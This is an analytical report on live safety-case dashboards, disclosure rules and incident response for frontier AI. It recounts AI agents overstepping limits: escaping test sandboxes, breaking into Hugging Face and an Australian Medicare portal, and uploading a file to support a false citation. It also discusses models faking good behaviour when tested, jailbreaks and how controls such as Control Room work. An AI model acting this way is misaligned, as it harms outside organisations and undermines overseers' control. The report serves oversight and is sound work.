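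All these figures assume that the tests are independent and represent real attacks. Two hundred rewordings of ten basic requests are closer to ten independent tests than to two hundred. If the developer trains its classifier on the test requests, the blocking rate will rise without any gain against new requests. Clymer and colleagues guard against this in their example by keeping the red team's requests out of training, except where the ordinary repair process picks them up. Real attackers also adapt. At a miss rate of 5%, someone who tries 14 unrelated wordings has about an even chance of getting at least one through, so the claim could be true and still offer little protection against a patient attacker.

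### How doubts add up

Suppose the top claim depends on five lower claims, and the developer is 95% confident in each. If the five are independent, the chance that they all hold is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If nobody knows how they are related, the chance is still at least 75%, because the chance that at least one fails is at most five times 5%, or 25%. It could be as high as 95% if the claims always held or failed together.

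Barrett and colleagues applied both methods to a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks. This part supports the claim that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its system offline within seven days. That allows one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the system down. They assigned made-up confidence figures of 60%, 90% and 80% to these three claims and included further doubts about the reasoning. Multiplication gave about 20%. Adding the doubts gave a result below zero, which Barrett and colleagues rounded up to zero.

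Barrett and colleagues then asked how much confidence each part would need for the whole to reach 95%. The fragment has seven components, counting the steps of reasoning, and each would need about 99.3%. They doubt that anyone can justify such figures for judgements about the future, and a full case has many more components. The three deadlines are also not independent. The same people and budget may serve all of them, so a single disruption could delay detection, revision and shutdown together. Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed the method that Barrett and colleagues used, advise using such figures mainly for less critical systems.

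Each additional necessary claim also lowers the total if it is uncertain, so a developer could raise its score by leaving claims out. Barrett and colleagues discuss adjusting the result by hand to compensate, but that makes it harder for others to reproduce. Separate lines of evidence for the same claim are a better remedy. If either of two tests would have caught a fault, and they work in different ways, the developer can reasonably be more confident in the claim than either test alone would allow.

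### False alarms

Adding indicators helps the developer notice real problems, but it also produces more alarms about nothing. Suppose a dashboard has 50 independent indicators, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm on any given day. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

That comes to about 144 days a year. If every alarm removed support from the top claim, the claim would be undetermined for much of the year for no good reason.

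To bring false alarms down to about one day in a hundred, each indicator would need a daily false alarm rate of roughly 0.02%. The developer can achieve this by loosening the thresholds, but would then miss more real faults. It could instead wait to raise an alarm until an indicator breaches its threshold two days in a row. If errors on different days were independent, false alarms would then occur on about 0.5% of days. But errors often persist. A misconfigured grader, for example, will probably be wrong the next day too. Waiting also delays the response by a day, which is acceptable for a slow decline in blocking rates but a poor idea for a suspected theft of model weights.

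Different indicators need different rules for when a claim's status changes. A single confirmed security breach should change the status at once. For a noisy measure of user behaviour, an analyst could first review the reading while the status stays the same for a stated number of hours. The developer has to set these rules in advance, because during an alarm it will have an obvious incentive to dismiss the reading as noise.

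A lack of warnings can also be misleading. Ratiu and colleagues propose "meta-indicators", which monitor the indicators themselves. One of them tracks system-level losses that no lower-level indicator had predicted. If an AI developer confirmed a case of serious misuse while every safeguard reading was green, it would have found a gap in its monitoring as well as a failed safeguard.

### A running estimate of risk

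A status has only a few values, so it can hide a steady decline. Denney and Pai describe one such decline, called practical drift, in which operators relax precautions a little at a time to improve performance, nothing bad happens, and the margin of safety shrinks. Their example is an aircraft that steers itself along the runway with a camera and a neural network. One precaution is to disconnect the network when it can't be trusted. In invented test data, this worked 24 times out of 32 (75%). Operators later let the aircraft stray further before disconnecting, to get more traffic through, and the precaution failed in 4 of 10 taxi operations, against a threshold of 2.

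Denney and Pai combine the old and new results into an estimate of 30 successes in 42, or 71%. They put this estimate, along with a revised figure for how often the runway markings are obscured, into a model of how accidents happen. The estimated chance of leaving the side of the runway rises from a baseline of 1.6 in 100,000 to 2.4 in 100,000, which is about one and a half times as high but still in the same risk category. After the operators also relax the emergency braking, the estimate reaches 24 in 100,000, which is 15 times the baseline and above the permitted level, even if no accident has occurred.

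The running estimate showed a problem that accident counts would have missed, but it responded slowly. The ten new operations alone gave a success rate of 60%, and the older tests kept the estimate above that. Giving older tests so much weight may be reasonable for an aircraft whose design stays the same, but an AI developer that had just replaced its model would have much less reason to do so.

Clymer and colleagues apply the same general idea to misuse of an AI assistant. Before release, the developer estimates the risk and doesn't deploy the assistant if the risk is above the limit. After release, the red team keeps working, sometimes for months on one line of attack, and may search the internet or buy jailbreaks on the black market as a real attacker would. The developer uses each discovery to update its estimate of how long it takes to get around the safeguards, then uses the uplift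 model to re-estimate yearly harm. Clymer and colleagues prefer continuous testing to periodic testing because it is difficult to estimate how the risk changes between tests.

The novice in the example needs 20 days without safeguards and 120 with them. Suppose that novices give up at a constant rate and last 30 days on average. The share still trying on day t is then e^(−t/30), or about 1.8% on day 120. Now suppose the red team finds a trick that cuts the extra delay from 100 days to 70. A novice then finishes on day 90, when about 5% are still trying, so the risk from this group is 2.7 times as high. The extra delay would still meet the sample screen's 60-day threshold, so the claim would stay green on that indicator despite the higher risk.

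The estimate's accuracy depends on the guess about how long novices keep trying. If they last 60 days on average, 13.5% are still trying on day 120, more than seven times as many as before. Few people attempt to make biological weapons, and those who do don't report how long they persisted, so data from the deployment would take a very long time to correct the guess. A running estimate like this is more reliable for detecting an increase in risk than for measuring its level.

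Clymer and colleagues have the developer act before the risk estimate reaches the limit. The developer forecasts the risk a month ahead, assuming that every safeguard fails now, and responds if the forecast is too high. The forecast assumes that an assistant without working safeguards is no more dangerous than the unguarded version, which seems fair. It also assumes that a published jailbreak doesn't change the number of attempts, which is harder to accept. A working jailbreak that spreads on social media might well attract people who would otherwise never have tried, and the developer would then have less time to respond than the forecast suggests.

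### Claims that no indicator can settle

Some claims in the tree could not be verified however much data the dashboard collected. Claim C1 is that helping novices is the only way the assistant could add serious harm. Tests can count successes along the routes experts have listed, but the dashboard would have no data on a route nobody has thought of. Barrett and colleagues describe the same problem with new kinds of cyberattack. A developer can promise to watch for them after release, but can't easily show that its monitoring would detect an attack unlike any seen before. They suggest putting more weight on the ability to recover from harm, which at least doesn't require anyone to predict its form.

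Habli is less pessimistic about surprises. He notes that most theories of safety hold that accidents are rarely total surprises, because the information existed but was hard to find, complicated to analyse or given low priority. If that is also true of AI, better monitoring would help even with risks that nobody has identified. But these theories come from older industries, whose machines didn't gain new abilities every few months.

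Another such claim is that the model behaves in use as it does in tests. If a model could recognise a test and behave well during it, it would pass as often as a harmless one, so by Bayes' rule no number of passes should change the reader's opinion of whether the model is harmless. Clymer and colleagues therefore have to argue that the deployment resembles the tests and that models do not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. This was a reasonable argument about the models of 2025, but it becomes weaker as models improve, and readers could not see that from the blocking rate.

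Readings from the current model do not show how an untested successor will behave. A developer can argue that the new model resembles the old one, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* includes comparisons between versions among its forms of argument. But such a comparison needs tests of the new model. Until those exist, the dashboard should show claims about the successor as undetermined, even if the claims about its predecessor were green when it was replaced.

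## What safety information do developers share now, and how often?

AI developers already share much of the information a safety case would use, but mainly when they release a model or when a legal deadline falls due. The most frequent routine report in the table below is due every three months. Incident reports have shorter deadlines, usually from 24 hours to 15 days.

| Item | Recipient | Frequency | Content | Outside check |
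|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety evaluations hub | Public | "Periodically" | Scores on four kinds of text-based test | None; OpenAI runs the tests and selects the results |
| System cards and addenda | Public | At release and after some updates | Test results and safeguards | Varies |
| Anthropic's risk reports | Public | Every three to six months | Risks of its models and adequacy of its safeguards | Outside review in some cases |
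| OpenAI's misalignment reports | Public | Within 6 or 12 business days; no limit for complex cases | Single incidents | None required |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Member companies | As matters arise | Vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities | None known |
| California: safety framework | Public | Reviewed at least yearly | How the developer manages catastrophic risk | Framework must cover independent assessments |
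| California: transparency report | Public | Before release of a new or substantially changed model | Capabilities, intended uses and results of risk assessments | None required |
| California: internal-use summary | State, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Catastrophic risk from the developer's own use of its models | None required |
| California: incident report | State | Within 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | Nature and date of the incident | None required |
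| New York: incident report (from 2027) | State | Within 72 hours | Serious safety incidents | None required |
| EU Code: model report | EU AI Office | At release, then at least every six months for the most capable models | Why the developer considers the risks acceptable | Outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| EU Code: incident report | EU AI Office | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Serious incidents, with later updates | None required |

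If a change happens at a random time, regulators learn of it after half the reporting interval on average, which is about 45 days for quarterly reports and 90 days for six-monthly ones. Clymer and colleagues give an example with a one-month period for repairing a jailbreak. A regulator who relied on quarterly reports would have about a two-in-three chance of learning of the jailbreak only after that period had ended.

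### What developers publish voluntarily

System cards give safety results at launch. OpenAI opened its *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) in May of that year to share results "on an ongoing basis". The hub's four kinds of test measure whether a model refuses requests for disallowed content, resists jailbreaks, gets facts right, and follows the higher-ranking instruction when two conflict. One of the jailbreak scores counts only the most effective tenth of attack techniques for each request. This is more useful than an average over all techniques, since a real attacker would choose one that works.

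OpenAI promised to update the hub periodically but set no schedule. It has probably done so at least once, because a later tutorial, *OpenAI Safety Evaluations Hub*, lists tests that the launch version didn't have, including a set called "Production Benchmarks". It is unclear how many other updates there have been. The hub is the closest thing to a public dashboard that OpenAI has offered, but even at launch it fell well short of a safety case. OpenAI called it a snapshot of a subset of its tests and set no score below which a model would count as unsafe, so readers could compare two models but couldn't tell which result would have stopped a release.

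More recent results appear in system cards and their addenda, which now come out often. Two of the eight latest entries on a late November 2026 copy of OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page are October updates on the same model, GPT-6 Luna. An addendum can show how a model has changed while in service. For example, OpenAI compared the August version of GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, with the version it launched on 3 October after working with more than 170 mental health experts. It reported that the October version gave 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour it wanted in sensitive conversations.

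It is harder to learn from these documents how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, because most published scores come from deliberately difficult tests. When OpenAI added tests in August 2026 of how its models treat teenagers, it warned readers not to take the scores as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in typical use. OpenAI did pilot an estimate of ordinary misbehaviour before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, using real conversations with the model's predecessor, with identifying details removed. This estimate is close to what a live dashboard would need, but it is a forecast made before release.

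Some figures are relative. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as an earlier model in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. That is encouraging, but readers can't compare a ratio with a threshold unless they also know the earlier model's rate. For a company that runs millions of tasks, half of 2% is a very different result from half of 0.02%.

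In late 2026 OpenAI also published how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, had changed over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls this release an "excellent sign". *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company wants to use perplexity alongside other tests to decide when a model has reached a level that requires stronger proof of safety. OpenAI has not specified that level. On a dashboard, perplexity would be a risk indicator without a threshold, and it would give no information about safeguards.

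*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compares eight release documents and safety frameworks from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and concludes that the evidence that matters most to a decision can remain inside the company. Anthropic's risk reports partly fill this gap. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months under the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in February 2026. Unlike a system card, a risk report can cover several models and explain why the company thinks the remaining risk is acceptable. Because the reports are periodic, readers can't use them to find out whether a safeguard failed last week.

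The companies also exchange some information privately. In 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. A member could use it to warn a competitor about a new jailbreak long before any public report appears. Regulators and the public are not parties to the agreement and cannot see how often members use it.

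### OpenAI's misalignment reports

In September 2026, OpenAI introduced its quickest form of public disclosure, a framework for reporting misalignment, which it defines as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Any employee can flag a possible incident, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Investigators then assess what happened, what they still don't know, whether it affected anyone outside the company, and whether to publish. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. It has set no timetable for complex cases, which are likely to include those a regulator would most want to hear about.

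The first six reports show how slow disclosure had been. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes a case from October 2025 in which OpenAI was testing whether a model could cite public data. The model couldn't find the information, so it uploaded a file to a temporary hosting site and tried to cite that. OpenAI disclosed this about eleven months later. In another case, from April 2026, several agents were supposed to complete a workbook using only local files. They struggled to share files, so one put the files on the public internet and sent the others a link.

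Faster publication doesn't help if a company decides that an event isn't worth reporting. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in spring 2026. Company officials knew, but the public only learned of it from Reuters in September. OpenAI said the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Under the new framework, the company still decides what to publish, though it says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators.

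OpenAI warned that its reports describe single cases and should not be read as evidence of how often such behaviour occurs. To calculate rates, a dashboard would also need the number of cases flagged and investigated and the amount of activity monitored.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places extra duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists the main duties for these large developers. They must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, and review it at least once a year. They must also publish a transparency report before deploying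 a new or substantially modified frontier model. According to Brookings, this report covers the model's capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and the results of catastrophic risk assessments. These documents would supply the scope line at the top of a dashboard and some of the evidence beneath it.

California receives some safety information that the public doesn't. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets out in writing, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of frontier models. The California Legislature's bill text provides a confidential channel for these summaries. This matters because a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and system cards usually appear only at release. But officials receive only a summary of the developer's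 assessment of the evidence, so they may not be able to tell which test result would change the conclusion.

The law also requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Critical incidents include unauthorised access to model weights, a loss of control that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to subvert safety controls. The file that OpenAI's model uploaded to support a false citation might well fall outside that list, as would many near misses. Members of the public can also report incidents.

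An incident report contains less than a dashboard entry would. It must give the nature of the incident, its date and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The list does not include which safety claim the incident affects. The state may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but the reports are exempt from California's public records law. *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (Los Angeles Times, 2025) reports that the public will see only combined, anonymous yearly figures, starting in 2027. An incident from January 2026 could therefore take a year or more to reach the public, without the company's name.

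Under SB 53, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and the state then checks what they say. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on the law from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, supports this approach but identifies several choices California still has to make, including how detailed the public frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. The report also calls on the state to strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI systems and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, two tasks that a dashboard would make more pressing.

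California already seems to want more than SB 53 provides. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November 2026 the state recommended legislation with safety and security standards and ongoing oversight requirements. The same week, the state sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta describing the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the software platform Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI's first set of misalignment reports covered six incidents. The 80 are an allegation, and the two counts may use quite different definitions, but a shared incident list with agreed definitions would at least show where the state and OpenAI disagree.

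SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the deadline for reporting serious incidents to 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. An auditor can examine a company's records more thoroughly than an official who reads summaries, but most of the readings on the sample screen would expire several times between audits.

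The European rules come closest to requiring a safety case. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" and to report serious incidents. A Code of Practice, published in 2025, sets out one way to comply. A provider that signs its safety chapter sends the EU AI Office a model report when it puts such a model on the market. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, state the safety margins, and describe the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Those conditions serve much the same purpose as thresholds and expiry dates on a dashboard.

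Signatories must update their model reports if they have reason to believe that the justification has been materially undermined. For their most capable models, they must update the reports at least every six months, with some exceptions. The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health and certain other harms. While an incident remains unresolved, the provider sends an update at least every four weeks. The AI Office can therefore follow a serious incident as it develops, but between incidents it relies on the provider to notice that its justification has weakened. The public sees at most a summary of the model report.

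OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices fit the Californian law and the EU Code. The framework's risk process applies to covered models that OpenAI has deployed externally. It applies to internal use only in some cases, for risks from getting round oversight. A dashboard built on this framework alone would show much less about models still in training than about deployed ones, even though OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during the company's own testing.

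### OpenAI's safety cases for training

In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful actions.) Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls such cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because models develop new and complex behaviour as they become more capable.

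The guidelines include several parts a live safety case would need. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds that block further work. They should store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, and use checkpoints from the training run to attack the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain the model. A live monitoring system should alert a person on call, and if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the affected run should pause automatically.

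IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, explains that under the guidelines several senior managers should review each safety case, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, and that each should be able to veto the training run. The managers in charge of the training would be responsible for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews. Giving several people a veto makes it harder for one executive to push a run through, but all of them work for the company. The guidelines also don't cover a model's later deployment.

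OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) states that the company has introduced safety cases and now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and board committee may also be involved. The company says its new outside assessments complement the safety cases, though Boise State Public Radio reports complaints that the assessors' access is too narrow.

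No full safety case for a frontier model in use is publicly known to have reached a regulator or the public. OpenAI isn't known to have published a safety case or given one to a government. Google DeepMind has let outsiders review a safety case about scheming, but it covers only that risk. Some of the confidential model reports at the EU AI Office may in effect be full safety cases, since the Code asks for a justification and its limits, but only the Office and the companies can confirm this.

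### Which parts of a dashboard already exist

A developer could fill in some of the sample screen from documents it already publishes. System cards identify the model and give test results, and Californian transparency reports describe its intended uses. OpenAI's addenda record some changes, and its misalignment reports describe incidents. These documents have different dates and often cover different versions of a model, so someone would have to check whether their contents can be shown together.

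The change log would be patchy, because outsiders sometimes learn of revisions only by watching the pages. ConductAtlas (2026), an automated tracker, detected on 5 September that OpenAI had removed links to several system cards from its safety page and added a "Load more" button. This was probably a layout change, but readers had to infer that themselves.

Anthropic's risk reports publicly give some of the reasoning behind its safety claims, and EU model reports should give more in confidence, including the conditions that would undermine that reasoning. Developers also share some information about who is responsible. SB 53 frameworks must describe how the company governs its decisions, and OpenAI has said which kinds of manager should be able to stop a training run, but neither provides a named owner for each claim.

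The following elements are not known to reach any outsider on a regular basis:

- the current status of each claim
- a list of open defeaters, with dates by which the developer must answer them
- safeguard readings from the system in use, with their thresholds, sample sizes and expiry dates
- a notice that monitoring has failed or that evidence is missing
- an automatic alert when a claim loses its support

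Developers already have some of this information. OpenAI aims to alert its own staff within 30 minutes, while California may wait three months for the routine summary. Connecting internal alerts to outside reporting would take some engineering, but it would be harder to agree on what each reading means for the safety case and which readings outsiders should receive.

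## Could shared live data speed up a coordinated response?

A response to an AI incident has five stages. Someone detects that something is wrong, finds out whose system caused it (attribution), notifies the people affected, decides what to do, and does it. A shared dashboard would mainly speed up notification, so the time it saves depends on how long the other stages take. Two incidents in 2026, both involving agents that OpenAI was running internally, have public timelines detailed enough to show this.

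### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and made it public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to an autonomous AI system, but the company didn't yet know which model was involved. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July. The next day it connected this activity to the attack and told Hugging Face, and on 21 July it announced its role (OpenAI, 2026).

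Most of the delay came before OpenAI noticed the activity, and notification then took about a day. OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists several warnings from before the attack. Suppose the company had shared a dashboard for its internal tests, with the claim that agents stay inside the test environment. The table shows what OpenAI knew on each date and, as an illustration, the status the claim might have had.

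| Date | What OpenAI knew | Status on the dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission | Refuted, if the team had entered what it saw |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert; staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test need not stop | Undetermined at best |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of a service in the test environment; staff took it offline | Refuted |
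| 7 July | Testing resumed after repairs | Supported, if someone accepted the repairs |
| 8–13 July | Nothing; agents reached the internet on 8 July and attacked from 11 July | Supported |
| 16 July | Hugging Face had reported an attack by an unknown model | Supported, perhaps with an open defeater |
| 19 July | An alert came at 12:03 UTC; staff began stopping the tests at 17:37 | Undetermined, then refuted |
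| 20 July | The activity was part of the attack on Hugging Face | Refuted, with an incident entry |

The dashboard would have shown the claim as green throughout the attack, because it can't report what the developer hasn't detected. It would have been more useful in May and June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The June alert came two weeks before the attack. If only a named person could restore the claim's support, as suggested earlier, someone would have had to sign a statement that the test was safe to continue.

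It is less certain that an outside official would have stepped in. A test of hacking skills is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, and the on-call staff had an explanation that probably sounded reasonable. The dashboard might have helped OpenAI's own managers more. The company says its incident response leaders did not realise in early July how significant the agents' communication with one another was. The public account of these earlier decisions comes mainly from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

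Attributing the attack took another four days after Hugging Face went public. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack, and each AI developer had records of its own agents' activity, but nobody had a standard way to compare the two. With a shared channel, Hugging Face could have asked every developer to search for matching activity. The attack was over by then, so the benefit would have been a faster clean-up. OpenAI later found that its agents had also used four accounts on four other services, and had to notify those services' owners.

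Hugging Face's staff ran into a second obstacle that a prearranged contact could have removed. They tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack commands. The staff switched to an open-weight model that they could run on their own machines. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users, but access would have been more useful on the first day.

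### The Medicare portal

In the second case, notification took much longer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September.

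The agency's security team found the email almost 36 hours later. The Prime Minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the government put the gap between the access and the email at 84 days.

Counting by Australian dates, about 92 days passed between the break-in and the news reaching the Prime Minister's office. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, at least 29 between that record and the email, and nine inside the government. Instant notification could therefore have saved around 38 days, or two fifths of the total. A dashboard would probably have shown nothing wrong during the first 54 days.

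OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The company's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that it had learned to inform people early, even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed the breach might never have come to light without the email. The agency apparently had no other warning, so the hole in the portal stayed open while OpenAI checked the facts. A 15-day deadline from discovery, like California's, would have expired on 27 August if it had covered this kind of incident.

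The delay inside the government had little to do with a lack of data. OpenAI wrote to a public mailbox for security tips, which attracts hoaxes and was checked once a day. By contrast, when OpenAI found a flaw in a software product during the events before the Hugging Face attack, it told the manufacturer the day after its staff discovered the compromise. Software companies are used to such reports and employ people to read them.

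A dashboard in a regulator's office might also not have alerted the agency that owned the portal. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and most of those organisations would never have access to an AI dashboard. The dashboard would therefore need to message named people as well as display a status. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

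### Warnings between developers

Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Other developers therefore had good reason to want details quickly. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes the pressure on OpenAI to provide them three days after it announced its role in the attack. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. It presented some findings at a security conference on 5 August and published the full report on 26 August, five weeks after the announcement.

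A thorough investigation can reasonably take five weeks, but at first a competitor running similar tests needs to know only what kind of protection failed and how to check its own for the same weakness. OpenAI could have sent a short warning with that information within days and corrected it later.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system for such exchanges. Governments would receive information about the development and deployment of models, including commercially sensitive details. Governments, participating developers and independent experts would receive information about risks, harms and safeguards, including near misses. Developers would receive information from the others only if they contributed their own, which gives them a reason to join.

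The rule makes sense for routine information but is hard to defend in an emergency. If one developer discovers that a common type of test environment is unsafe, a company that isn't warned because it contributes nothing could still cause an accident that harms people outside it. Urgent warnings should go to every frontier developer, perhaps with fewer technical details for those that don't take part.

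Recipients also need to know how serious a warning is before they have studied it. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed international standards with common severity levels and reporting thresholds for AI incidents. NDTV Profit reports that the proposal also calls for secure channels between governments and the operators of critical infrastructure. OpenAI suggests building on existing cooperation among countries including India, Japan, the UK and Canada. The standards would help settle when a company must report a problem but not when it must stop work, because they would not automatically require licences or government approval for new models.

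OpenAI is developing severity levels for its own use as well. They will cover attempts to get past boundaries, unauthorised coordination between agents, and ways round other organisations' security. A simple common scale could have four levels:

1. An agent tries to leave its test environment and fails.
2. It gets out but does not enter anyone else's systems.
3. It enters another organisation's systems.
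4. It causes continuing or widespread harm there.

The unauthorised internet access in May would have been at least level 2 on this scale, and the Medicare breach level 3. The on-call staff in June could still have misjudged what they saw, but they would have had to choose a level and carry out its duties.

Under coordinated pausing, a developer that finds a serious failure stops the affected work as well as warning the others, who check their own systems. Those with the same weakness stop too, and each developer resumes after passing an agreed test. The purpose is to make it less damaging for a company to be honest about a failure. A company that pauses alone may lose ground to its competitors, which gives it a reason to treat the failure as minor.

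OpenAI has recently accepted the competitive disadvantage of pausing alone and set its own conditions for resuming. In August, it kept a significant number of workloads paused until they met its new security standard. After an internal model got past network restrictions on 20 September, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. If competitors with the same weakness had also stopped, OpenAI would have lost less ground to them.

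A company could abuse such an agreement by exaggerating a problem to slow down its rivals, or by falsely claiming to have checked its systems. A shared dashboard could make lying about checks riskier by showing whether each developer had checked its systems, what it found and whether it had stopped the affected work. Someone would still have to verify the entries. Competition law may also limit what rivals can agree to.

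### An illustrative set of triggers

A trigger is a change in status that obliges a named party to act within a set time. The table shows triggers that the parties might agree on. The time limits are invented, and real triggers would need to be tested in drills before anyone relied on them.

| Event | Who must be told | Time limit | Action | Who may lift the measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of a running test fails | Developer's duty officer | At once | Stop the test if monitoring is not back within an hour | Owner of the affected claim |
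| An agent under test reaches a network or system that is off limits | Developer's head of security, then the regulator | 30 minutes, then 24 hours | Stop the test and keep its records | A safety manager who does not run the test |
| An agent appears to have entered another organisation's systems | That organisation and its national cybersecurity agency | 24 hours, with unconfirmed facts marked | Stop similar tests and send technical details | Developer's safety committee, after hearing from the organisation |
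| An organisation reports an attack by an unidentified AI agent | All frontier developers, through the cybersecurity agency | 24 hours | Each developer searches its records and answers within 48 hours | The agency |
| One developer finds a weakness that others may share | All frontier developers and their regulators | 48 hours | Each checks its systems within three days; those affected stop the risky work | Each developer, after a retest that its regulator has seen |
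| A jailbreak defeats the safeguards against biological misuse | Regulator | 24 hours | Restrict biology answers; repair within one month | Head of safeguards, after the red team has tried the repair |
| Two or more developers confirm the same serious failure | All frontier developers and their regulators | At once | Pause that kind of work for up to 14 days | Ends automatically; regulators may extend it once, with published reasons |

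In the Hugging Face case, the second trigger would have saved the most time. A regulator would have heard about the unauthorised internet access by about 27 May, more than six weeks before the attack. The search for an unidentified attacker would have saved only about a day, since a developer that used all the time allowed would have answered on 19 July. In the Medicare case, Services Australia would have received its notice by 13 August, four weeks earlier than it did. These are best cases, and they assume OpenAI's staff would have recognised the events as triggers.

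For the most serious measures in the table, the person who wants the work to continue is not the person who can allow it. OpenAI plans to clarify the same decision rights internally, including who may pause work, who isolates systems and who approves their return. The regulator in the table can extend a joint pause but can't order one because of a dashboard reading. Without that limit, developers' permission to work would depend on dashboard alarms, and they would have much less reason to share early doubts.

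### Stopping within 35 seconds

OpenAI can now carry out one of these actions in under a minute. In November 2026 it introduced Control Room, a system that can stop research jobs from getting further output from a model. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each job has an ID number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. When a monitoring system or a researcher orders a stop, Control Room refuses the job's later requests. Output can continue for up to 35 seconds after the order because the system briefly stores earlier permissions to cope with heavy traffic.

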